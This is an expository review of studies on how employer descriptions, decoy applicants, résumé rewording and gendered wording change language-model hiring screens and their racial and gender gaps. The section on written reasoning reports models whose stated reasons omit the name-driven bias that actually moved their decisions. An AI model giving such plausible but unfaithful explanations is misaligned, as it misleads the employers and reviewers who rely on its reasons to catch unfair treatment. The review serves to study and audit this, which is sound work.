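# Sensitivity of language model decisions to irrelevant context, and how to test for unfair dependence

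## What does it mean for a decision to depend on an irrelevant cue?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that responds to text with text. Employers and recruitment platforms have begun to use these models to screen job applications and select applicants to interview. The model's answer can depend on anything in the text it receives, called the prompt. Besides qualifications, a screening prompt usually includes details such as the applicant's name and perhaps pronouns, the hiring company's name, a description of its culture, and the number of people who have applied. Only some of these details should affect the decision. Fairness researchers want to know when a detail irrelevant to fitness for the job has changed who gets an interview, and in particular when a description of the employer has changed how much an applicant's race or gender affects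 the decision.

### From application to decision

A full screening prompt looks much like the one used in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). It first gives the model the role of a candidate screening agent. An anti-bias instruction then tells the model not to let race, gender or similar traits affect its decision. The job description and résumé follow. In fuller versions, the job description includes an employer description with the company's name, sometimes its location, and text about its culture from its public careers page. Some versions add a selectivity rule after the résumé, under which the company has more than 200 applications and can interview only 10 people. The prompt ends by telling the model to answer "Yes" or "No". In one variant, the model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, its chain of thought, before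 answering.

Other researchers ask models for different outputs. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked for a priority score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applications with ties allowed. Their prompts were a few sentences long and didn't describe the employer. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a salary, list ten suitable jobs and write a short recommendation. A yes-or-no decision is the coarsest of these outputs, since two applicants can get the same answer even if one barely passed. Researchers therefore run hundreds or thousands of applications and compute the interview rate, the share of applicants whom the model recommends for interview.

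### Candidate cues and context cues

A candidate cue is a detail about the applicant that may signal membership of a group. Names are the usual example, but Karvonen and Marks also tried a résumé line placing the applicant in the alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. A context cue is a detail about the employer, the job or the task that is the same for every applicant, such as the company name, the culture text or the selectivity rule.

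A candidate cue, such as a name, can directly favour one applicant over a rival for the same job because only one of them has it. A context cue, such as the company text, is the same for both applicants, so it can hurt one group more than another only by changing how the model treats some candidate cue. To test whether the company text changes the weight of a name, an experimenter has to vary both. Varying only the company text shows whether the model becomes stricter, and varying only the names shows how the groups fare under one particular prompt.

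Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the job. A driving licence matters for a courier but hardly for a bookkeeper. Spurious dependence is a change in decisions caused by a detail that has no bearing on fitness for the job. Legitimate tailoring is a change that follows from what the job requires and applies equally to all groups, an idea close to what US employment law calls job-relatedness. Names are convenient for testing because no job requires a particular one. It is less clear whether a membership is irrelevant. In the 2004 field experiment *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan used names rather than affiliation with a minority group because they thought such affiliations might convey more than race.

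### The paired test

Comparing how often real Black and White applicants get interviews does not settle whether employers discriminate, because employers know things about applicants that researchers do not. Some researchers instead sent matched pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors differ only in race, and the actors knew what the study was for. Written applications avoid both problems. British researchers were using them around 1970, and Bertrand and Mullainathan did so in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements with 4,870 invented résumés, randomly giving each a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, or an African-American-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding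 names. Because the names were assigned randomly, no other feature of the résumés could account for the difference. Researchers using this method acknowledged that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may overlook the name, and that a name can suggest social class as well as race.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The applications were sent in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. This gap varied considerably between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The gender gap varied even more, with a standard deviation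 of 2.7 points. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average gap of zero across many employers therefore doesn't rule out unequal treatment at a large number of them.

We cannot tell from the field data which feature of a company produced its gap, because companies differ in their recruiters, procedures and local managers as well as their names. With a language model, the experimenter can change only the employer's description.

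Paired tests can also be controlled more tightly with a model than with human recruiters. A paired test uses two versions of one application that differ in a single respect. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would get suspicious, so field researchers vary the résumés and rely on randomisation to balance the other differences. A model that handles each prompt separately doesn't remember the first version, so the two can match word for word apart from the detail being tested.

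Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 such pairs on each of 14 models, with a short prompt that gave the firm, job title and location and demanded one word, yes or no. Most pairs received the same answer twice and so contribute nothing to the gap; the information lies in the pairs that split. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from May 2023, 953 pairs split in favour of the White name and 443 in favour of the Black name. The difference in interview rates follows directly:

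(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test, the standard check for paired yes-or-no data, compares the two counts of split pairs. Its statistic here is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186, and any value above 3.84 would be unlikely if both directions were equally probable. None of the models from 2024 or later favoured White names. Some, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no detectable gap, and the rest had gaps in the other direction of up to 3.01 points. Vohra and Ravikiran found much the same with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The shortlisting rate was 56%, and the difference between Black and White names was 0.2 points, well within chance. It seems fair to start by assuming that current models treat names nearly equally under a bare prompt. That assumption does not extend to prompts with a long employer description,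 which neither experiment used.

A paired test shows that the output depends on whatever the experimenter changed, but not which part of the change mattered. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and all five models they tested gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. But the versions differed in describing words ("decisive" against "empathetic", for instance) as well as in names and pronouns. When they varied the name line and the describing words independently on 300 résumés, the name line accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in cases where its effect was detectable, and the describing words accounted for the rest.

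A single pair is also weak evidence because a model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Karvonen and Marks give an example in which Claude 4 Sonnet, screening for the technology company Meta, recommended a résumé headed Tamika Williams (she/her) and rejected the same résumé headed Todd Baker (he/him). Race and gender changed together, so the pair cannot show which of them mattered, or whether a second run would produce the same decisions. Answering these questions requires many pairs, varied one cue at a time.

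### Three ways an employer description can change decisions

An employer description can make a model stricter or laxer with all candidates. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's description to a simple prompt, the average interview rate fell from 87% to 40% for Mistral Small 24B and from 95% to 80% for Google's Gemma-2 27B. A company that wants exceptional people might well want a stricter standard, but a famous name could also trigger one for no good reason.

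An employer description can also change how much each qualification counts. If a hospital and a games studio are both hiring programmers, the hospital's description gives a reason to value years of work with confidential records, while the studio's gives a reason to value finished side projects. The same two applicants may therefore rank in the opposite order for the two jobs, even if the overall interview rate stays the same. In the Meta case above, Claude's written reasoning listed a military and government background as a possible poor match under both names. That reasoning may not reflect what drove the answer, but it illustrates the kind of consideration an employer description introduces.

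Finally, the description can change the group gap, which is the difference in interview rate or score between two groups with the same qualifications. This may happen if the description makes a credential help applicants with one name more than applicants with another. Human employers did something similar in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. A better résumé raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for African-American names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, so the gap grew from 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points.

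All three changes can happen at once, and a drop in the overall interview rate does not distinguish between them. Some notation helps. Write R(g, c) for the interview rate of group g in context c. For two groups A and B with the same qualifications, the group gap in that context is

G(c) = R(A, c) − R(B, c),

and the effect on the gap of moving from context c0 to context c1 is

G(c1) − G(c0).

Rearranged, this is the change in A's interview rate minus the change in B's, so it measures how much more the new context changed one group's rate than the other's. Any effect the context has equally on both groups cancels out.

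Suppose a model chooses to interview half of each group when the prompt has no added context. The experimenter then adds a description of a bank in one run and a description of an airline in another.

| Prompt | R(A, c) | R(B, c) | Gap G(c) | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 50% | 50% | 0 points | – |
| With the bank's description | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 0 points |
| With the airline's description | 30% | 20% | 10 points | +10 points |

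Group B loses 30 points either way, so its members could not tell from their own results whether the employer was strict or unfair. If the groups are equally large, the airline's description even looks milder, with 25% interviewed overall. Only a comparison with group A reveals the gap.

Both patterns occur in real models. With the same anti-bias instruction and the same Meta text, Gemma-2 27B went from interviewing 95.1% of Black-named and 94.7% of White-named applicants to 72.1% and 71.7%. Both rates fell by 23 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. Mistral Small 24B went from 91.0% and 90.1% to 50.9% and 36.0%, which widened the gap by 14 points. This is one example of the finding that real employer descriptions can open gaps that don't appear with a bare prompt.

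The same subtraction works for scores and for other context cues. Keita and colleagues used it to compare two roles assigned to the model, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. In GPT-3.5, which has since been retired, the senior role raised salary estimates by $2,930 on average, and the gap in favour of men fell from $1,130 to $829.

G(c1) − G(c0) can mislead in two ways. It is zero when the gap is equally large in both contexts, so both gaps must be reported alongside it. It can also reflect a change in strictness rather than in preference, because yes-or-no decisions have a cutoff. A small bonus for a name changes almost no decisions when nearly every applicant is far above the cutoff, but it changes many when the cutoff rises to the middle of the field. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models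 write acceptance or rejection emails from 820 templates in which only the first name changed. Mistral 7B accepted 98.5% of both White men and White women when the template called the applicant highly qualified, and almost nobody when it called the applicant unqualified. When the template said "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 52.8% of the men and 42.9% of the women. A gap that appears under a demanding employer's description may therefore come from an existing preference that has started to affect decisions. This distinction makes no difference to the applicant who misses the interview, but it affects where to look for a remedy.

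The employer description can still be relevant, but its relevance depends on which part of the decision it changes. A description that stresses patience with customers is a reason to value shop-floor experience, and a shortage of interview slots is a reason to turn more people away. Neither is a reason to treat the same record differently under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The airline in the example may have excellent reasons for wanting fewer recruits, or different ones. Those reasons could justify interviewing 20% of both groups, or 30% of both, but not 30% of one and 20% of the other when their qualifications are the same.

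## What happens when a real employer's description is added to the prompt?

In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks took a screening prompt under which language models treated Black and White names almost equally, added text that real companies publish about themselves, and measured the racial gap again. The gap grew in all seven models they compared, favouring Black applicants in each.

### The experiment

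The résumés belonged to real information technology workers. Veldanda and colleagues used résumés from the same collection in a 2023 test, in which a simple anti-bias instruction removed gaps by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks took 120 résumés from the collection and made four versions of each, with a Black male, Black female, White male or White female name. They dropped nine very long résumés from most runs. Each racial group therefore had between 220 and 240 applications per condition, so one percentage point corresponds to about two applications.

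Four of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. The other three were the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. Another, taken from a 2023 paper by Tamkin and colleagues, prohibited discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups. A third was to look for hidden assumptions and consider whether a requirement the applicant lacked was necessary. The longest was a three-paragraph argument that favouring candidates by race, in either direction, replaces one bias with another. The paper's charts average the results over all four.

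For Meta, the researchers listed mid-level IT jobs in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, asked the model to keep the company's culture in mind, and reproduced much of Meta's careers page, with values such as "Move fast" and "Build awesome things". They wrote similar prompts for General Motors, without a location, and for Palantir, with a job in Texas.

### How large the gaps were

The table shows results averaged over the four instructions, for prompts that required only a yes or no answer. A positive gap favours Black or female applicants.

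| Model | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, with Meta | Racial gap, simple prompt | Racial gap, with Meta | Gender gap, simple prompt | Gender gap, with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
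| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

Adding Meta's description had a clearer effect on the racial gaps than on the gender gaps. All seven average racial gaps were below 2 points under the simple prompt, and five were above 6 with the description. GPT-4o already favoured women by almost 4 points under the simple prompt, and the description added only about 2 points to that gap. Gemma-2 27B's gender gap hardly changed.

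The averages also don't show how much the gap varied between instructions, and no single wording worked well for every model. With Meta's description, Mistral's racial gap was 4.1 points under the ban on both kinds of discrimination and 14.9 points under the request to check hidden assumptions. But under the same ban, Gemini's gap was 10.8 points, nearly its largest.

When the researchers gave the four open-weight models General Motors' text along with the selectivity rule, the average racial gap ranged from 2.5 points for Gemma-3 27B to 5.7 for Mistral. The gap was smaller than with Meta's text for three of the models, but larger for Gemma-2 27B, at 5.3 points compared with 2.1. Palantir's text also led the commercial models to favour Black and female applicants. The effect is therefore not unique to Meta, though all three companies are large American employers and all the résumés came from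 one occupation.

The published error bars are probably somewhat too narrow. Karvonen and Marks treated the results from the four instructions as independent samples, but the same résumés appear in all four. A résumé that does better under a Black name with one instruction is likely to do so with others. This matters little for a gap of 9 or 10 points but more for a gap of 2.

### Reasoning and the selectivity rule

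The researchers next asked the commercial models to reason briefly before answering, first with Meta's description alone and then with the added selectivity rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody under that rule, so the researchers replaced it with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each cell gives the average racial gap in points, followed by the interview rate.

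| Model | Meta, yes or no only | Meta, with reasoning | Meta, with reasoning and selectivity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (4 Sonnet in the first column, 3.5 Sonnet in the others) | 8.9 (68%) | 2.4 (84%) | 7.8 (62%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 (49%) | 0.1 (87%) | 7.4 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 (59%) | 3.8 (80%) | 4.6 (20%) |

Karvonen and Marks summarise these results by saying that reasoning removes the gap and selectivity brings it back. This describes Gemini well but fits GPT-4o poorly. GPT-4o still had a gap of nearly 4 points when it reasoned, and the selectivity rule hardly changed that gap. For Claude, the first column comes from a different model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

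GPT-4o's figures also show why a gap in points is hard to interpret without the interview rate. With an interview rate of 20% and a gap of 4.6 points, the model chose 22.3% of Black-named applicants and 17.7% of White-named ones, so Black-named applicants were about a quarter more likely to be chosen. When the prompt told the model to check hidden assumptions, the rates were 12.6% and 6.3%, so they were twice as likely to be chosen.

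Averaged over the four instructions, all three models selected well over one applicant in ten for interview. Only GPT-4o, under the hidden-assumptions instruction, selected about one in ten. This is unsurprising, because each prompt contained a single résumé and the model had no other applicants to compare it with. The rule is also inconsistent, because it allows 10 interviews for more than 200 applications, which is about 5% rather than 10%. In practice, the rule made the models more likely to reject applicants in general.

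### Did the models only become stricter?

The gaps in these tables tend to be large where interview rates are moderate and small where nearly everyone passes. Reasoning made Gemini's gap disappear, but it also raised the model's interview rate from 49% to 87%. A stricter cutoff can expose a small existing preference, so Meta's description might only have made the cutoff stricter.

The detailed results allow a rough check for Claude 4 Sonnet, because two of its conditions have almost the same overall interview rate. Under the simple prompt with the ban on both kinds of discrimination, it selected 81.1% of White-named applicants and 82.4% of Black-named applicants for interviews. With Meta's description and the instruction to check hidden assumptions, it selected 78.3% and 85.8%. The overall rate was about 82% both times, but the gap grew from 1.4 points to 7.5.

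The instructions differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the employer description. But the instruction alone does not seem to explain the change either, because with the simple prompt, the hidden-assumptions wording gave a gap of only 1.8 points, at an interview rate of 92%. For this model at least, the employer description probably did more than make screening stricter. There is no such comparison for Mistral. Its interview rate fell by more than half, so stricter screening could account for much of the increase.

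### Which part of the description mattered?

Meta's description added a famous name, three locations, a long passage of corporate prose and a request to keep the culture in mind. Karvonen and Marks did not add these one at a time or include a control with neutral text of the same length. Their results therefore show the effect of pasting in an employer's careers page, as a real employer might, but not whether the name "Meta" alone would have been enough to produce it.

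The researchers tested the effect of one part of Meta's page, a section on accessibility and engagement. It mentioned employee resource groups, people from all backgrounds, and the need for "as many different voices as we can get", which a model might interpret as a wish to hire more Black and female staff. When the researchers deleted everything from that section's heading onwards and reran the three commercial models, the gaps in favour of Black and female applicants remained similar in size.

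This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models were merely following the company's stated preference for diversity, but the shortened text could still have suggested such a preference. It contained the phrases "Serve everyone" and "Promote economic opportunity", along with a claim that Meta's tools "level the playing field". It also named Meta, which a model may associate with diversity programmes that aren't mentioned in the prompt. The texts for General Motors and Palantir can't settle the matter because they still included language about inclusion and varied backgrounds.

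An unrelated audit supports the same conclusion. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes a test in which models rated women and people of colour higher, and still did so when researchers changed the hiring school district from a diverse one to a predominantly White one. If the models were tailoring their choices to an employer's supposed wish for diversity, the ratings should have changed at least somewhat.

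A more serious limitation is that the prompts mostly left out detailed job descriptions, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. The model was given a lot of information about Meta's values but almost none about the job, except that it was a mid-level IT position. A recruiter with so little information about the job would also have to rely on vague impressions. A list of required skills might shrink the gap by giving the model more concrete criteria, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

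### What the written reasoning left out

An employer may not be able to catch unfair decisions by reading the reasons a model gives for them. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning from conditions with a statistically significant gap. They first searched for keywords and then had GPT-4o review the text.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely, using the longer reasoning it learned to produce in training. To stop it from rejecting nearly everyone, they softened the selectivity rule to allow 20 interviews instead of 10, which brought the interview rate to 39%. Black and female applicants had an advantage of 10 to 11 points. Changing the name and pronouns flipped the decision on 63 résumés. Again, neither race nor gender came up in the reasoning.

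Some of those flips may have been chance variation between runs, with no bias to disclose in the reasoning. But chance would favour each group about equally often, so the overall advantage shows that the name changed the decision in a good number of cases.

The explanations were still plausible. In the pair of applications headed Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, Claude listed the same engineering degree, long experience and military background both times. It called the core IT skills transferable for Williams, but decided that a mostly military and government career might not put Baker in the top tier. A reviewer in real hiring would see only one of these judgements, and either would look reasonable alone.

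Almost any résumé can support a case for or against the candidate. A model can also screen résumés without working through written steps, which a long calculation might require, so it can reach a decision on other grounds and then produce reasons that fit. We would expect a sensible explanation from both a fair model and a biased one, so it is weak evidence of fairness.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used the same résumés and Meta job with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude 4 Sonnet. They had a language model suggest attributes that might sway a decision, produced paired versions of the applications for each attribute, and tested whether the decisions differed. They kept an attribute only if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models had a largely unmentioned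 preference for female applicants, and five had one for Black applicants. None had one in the opposite direction. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than most that Karvonen and Marks found with bare yes-or-no answers, as we would expect if reasoning reduces them.

Grok 4.1 Fast, however, often remarked on what a name suggested about race. On one race-related attribute it did so in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Even Claude 4 Sonnet cited race too often on one racial attribute to count as silent. Differences in method may explain the contrast with the earlier finding of no mentions at all. Arcuschin and colleagues changed affiliations as well as names, and counted a remark that race was "not a factor" as a mention. The model they used to detect mentions also tended to find too many.

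Arcuschin and colleagues came closest to a rerun on newer models, but they always included the Meta job, so their results do not show what the employer description added. Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran tested models from 2026 but left out long descriptions. None of these studies shows whether adding a careers page still shifts the decisions of a model released in 2026.

### Why the gaps favoured Black and female applicants

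Of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured White names, as human recruiters did in the field experiments. Models trained on human writing might be expected to share that preference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models with gender results, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and the other two had no detectable gap.

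The change also appears among OpenAI's models. After GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, which favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and later GPT-5.4-mini, which had no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. That may be right for OpenAI, but it doesn't fit every developer, since GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, more than most of the 2024 models. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the panel from 2023, so the evidence for a reversal between generations depends heavily on it.

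Karvonen and Marks included an anti-bias instruction in all their tabulated conditions, so the instruction itself might have prompted the models to favour Black and female applicants. Gao and colleagues used no such instruction in the short prompts they built from about 6,000 real advertisements, and small gaps in the same direction still appeared. An anti-bias instruction is therefore not necessary for gaps in this direction to appear. It could still contribute to the size of the gap when the prompt includes a long employer description, but testing this would require running those prompts without the instruction.

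Post-training is a more likely source. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Arcuschin and colleagues suggested that this second stage, in teaching models to avoid harming disadvantaged groups, may overcorrect. They had no direct evidence for this and proposed comparing models before and after post-training.

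Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, made that comparison with ten matched pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants with different qualifications, across 177 occupations. The résumés explicitly stated race, gender and disability. Post-training increased the advantage of female and Black applicants about fivefold. Across all 20 post-trained models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, women were chosen 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black applicants 8% more often than White ones.

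Part of that increase reflects a general rise in the models' sensitivity to what résumés contain. Before post-training, nothing in the résumés had much effect on their decisions. Post-training raised the weight on education, experience and skills by 235% to 352%. The advantages for women and Black applicants rose somewhat faster, by 396% and 413%. But post-training increased the penalty for disabled applicants, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models simply learned to favour every disadvantaged group. In the safety training data for Olmo-3, the one family whose data are fully open, the researchers found less material advocating equal standing for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. This suggests that the content of the training data matters, though the evidence comes from a single family.

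In the same experiment, post-trained models gave women and Black applicants more credit for the same skills and work experience. An employer description that stresses exceptional talent might make the model give those credentials more weight, which would widen the gap. This is a conjecture, because Wang and colleagues didn't vary the employer.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) also compares models before and after post-training, and finds a smaller shift in the same direction. Before post-training, Gemma 3 put Black applicants at a disadvantage while GLM 4 gave them a slight advantage, so it is hard to argue that developers set out to correct a single natural bias.

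Even if post-training is the cause, it's unclear whether developers intended the result. A company might tolerate it for commercial reasons, since a model that turned away Black or female applicants would cause a scandal. Favoring them could look safer, even though discrimination in either direction is illegal in the United States. The effect could also be accidental, because training a model to sound educated, polite and harmless may also teach it the political views common among people who write that way. The published experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure models' behavior, not developers' intentions.

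Some explanations instead attribute the effect to the prompt. A model given Meta's name might imitate how it expects a screener at a Californian technology company to behave. The results for General Motors and for Palantir in Texas weaken that idea a little. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) weakens it further, since the five models it tested favoured women when the employer was presented as a Japanese company, and rated them higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. A model imitating a traditionally male-dominated employer should have favoured men.

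The direction of the bias varies, though. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which women did better but Black men did worse than equally qualified applicants. Averaging the results for Black men and Black women could hide the penalty for Black men. The form of the question also matters. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models often chose the candidate with the female name when comparing two people, but came close to parity when assessing résumés one at a time. The forced choices that Wang and colleagues used may therefore produce larger advantages than an ordinary yes-or-no screen would.

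### Employer texts that work in the other direction

The companies in the Karvonen and Marks experiment all present themselves as welcoming. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried less welcoming language. They wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements, each pair for the same job title. One version promised equal opportunity and structured evaluation, while the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style", phrases modelled on the way elite firms have favoured people from privileged backgrounds. Six small open-weight models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, then rated from 1 to 10 how well the job suited a candidate whose race was stated in the prompt.

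The exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The effect sizes ranged from 0.65 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every score in one group falls below every score in the other. In a separate set of advertisements, competitive and dominant language lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.31. The job titles in those advertisements changed along with the language (a sales strategist in one version, a care coordinator in the other), so this comparison isolates the effect of wording less well than the one for race.

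These findings are compatible with the deletion test on Meta's text. Removing a passage about diversity leaves a fairly neutral description, whereas asking for people who "mirror our long-standing enterprise culture" suggests that some candidates are unwanted. The task also differed. A model asked how well a job suits someone might give a low score because it predicts that the person would be unhappy there, which would be a kind of advice to the applicant. But an employer who used that score to shortlist applicants would still exclude that person.

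The largest experiment in this area also found women at a disadvantage. *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, presented in August 2026, used 385,395 Chinese job advertisements and several models that its abstract does not name. The researchers independently varied each candidate's gender, grades and university, and had the models select and rank candidates for each advertisement. High grades helped women much less than men, and high-achieving women had 35% lower odds of selection than high-achieving men. Women also benefited less from a degree from an elite university.

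The penalty grew when the prompt simulated time pressure, which has nothing to do with an applicant's merits. It also varied with occupation and with how gendered the organisation's language was. The advertisements, the candidates and probably the models differed from those in the American experiments, so we can't tell which difference reversed the direction of the effect. An employer in China who relied on the American results would look for a disadvantage to men and could miss one for the best-qualified women.

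## Which other irrelevant details change a model's decision?

Deleting the company description from a hiring prompt removes only one irrelevant influence. Researchers have also changed models' hiring decisions by adding an applicant with no chance of being hired, reformatting a résumé or swapping one flattering adjective for another. Outside hiring, a few typos can change the advice a model gives a patient.

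### A third applicant who should not matter

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the attraction effect, which marketing researchers first documented in shoppers in 1982. In one test, the prompt described two qualifications for a nursing job as equally important and listed three candidates.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
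|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The target and the competitor are mirror images, so a recruiter who follows the instructions has no reason to prefer either. The decoy is worse than the target on both criteria, so nobody should hire it, but it beats the competitor on patient care. People shown all three tend to pick the target more often than they would without the decoy, perhaps because the target is easy to compare with the decoy and clearly better. This breaks a basic rule of consistent choice, which is that adding an option may make existing options less popular but should never make one of them more popular.

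For each of six jobs, the researchers had the model choose first between the target and the competitor, and then among those two and a decoy. The bias is how much the decoy raises the probability of choosing the target. Models also favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers ran every order and averaged the results. The decoy helped the target in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. In the sixth job, mechanical engineer, the decoy helped with GPT-4 only when it had the same degree as the target. In one ordering of the nurse candidates, adding the decoy took GPT-4 from almost never choosing the target to almost always choosing it.

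The decoy's gender also mattered for GPT-3.5, because the decoy helped only a target with the same pronoun. In two jobs, a male decoy lowered the chances of the woman who was a better candidate than him. GPT-4 showed no consistent gender pattern. A long warning that explained the decoy effect with a worked example did not reliably reduce the effect in either model.

Decoys can arise by accident, for instance when a recruitment database holds an old copy of someone's CV. Valkanova and Yordanov also point out that an applicant could create one by submitting a second, deliberately worse application. Both models date from 2023 and the candidates had only two qualifications each, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models reading full CVs. The bias also arises only when the model compares candidates side by side, so an employer can avoid it by having the model score each application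 separately.

### The same record, written differently

Even when a model scores each résumé separately, the score can depend on how the résumé is written. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. They wrote every résumé as a bulleted list and then made four more versions. One added padding, another turned the bullets into paragraphs, a third had the polished tone of AI-written prose, and the last imitated the jumbled text that software sometimes extracts from a file. An automatic check discarded versions that lost a required fact or added a skill.

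Each model scored the résumés one at a time, and the researchers compared the scores of every pair of candidates for the same job. A rewrite changed the result of between 28.5% and 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at scoring stronger candidates above weaker ones, but 29.6% of its comparisons still changed.

These rates overstate the problem, because they include changes from a win to a tie and changes that correct a mistake. In a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally qualified, so the slightest movement in a score was enough to change the decision. All the models were open-weight models from 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be steadier.

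Jumbled text changed 47% of comparisons in Qwen2.5 7B, the only model for which the researchers published a breakdown. AI polish changed 40%, paragraphs 38% and padding 25%. Polished prose is arguably relevant to a job that involves writing, whereas jumbled text is a file-conversion fault that is irrelevant to any job and that the applicant usually can't see.

### Names, pronouns and describing words

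Real applications seldom signal gender or race through the name alone, so Keita and colleagues changed several cues together in the experiment where every model estimated slightly higher salaries for men. The applicants belonged to six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White). The models read each version twice, once in the role of the senior expert trained in fairness and once in the role of a regular recruiter who often relied on intuition under time pressure.

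The men's advantage appeared in both roles and within all six groups. Differences between the groups were much less consistent. In the regular role, 19 of 30 comparisons were statistically significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

The smaller experiment on 300 résumés varied the name line and the describing words independently. It shows that similar gaps had different sources in different models. The figures below give the percentage by which the male form raised the salary estimate. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from chance.

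| Model | Regular recruiter: name line | Regular recruiter: describing words | Senior expert: name line | Senior expert: describing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | +1.03 | −0.19* | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45* | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47* | +2.85 |

An auditor who swapped only names and pronouns would have found nothing wrong with GPT-4o-mini. But women would still be at a disadvantage with this model if they called themselves "empathetic" more often than men did, and men called themselves "decisive" more often than women did.

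The describing words may be relevant to the decision. The male versions could include phrases such as "business leader", which an employer might fairly read as a claim about experience. The name line gives no information about experience, so the effects in the name columns are the clearer case of spurious dependence.

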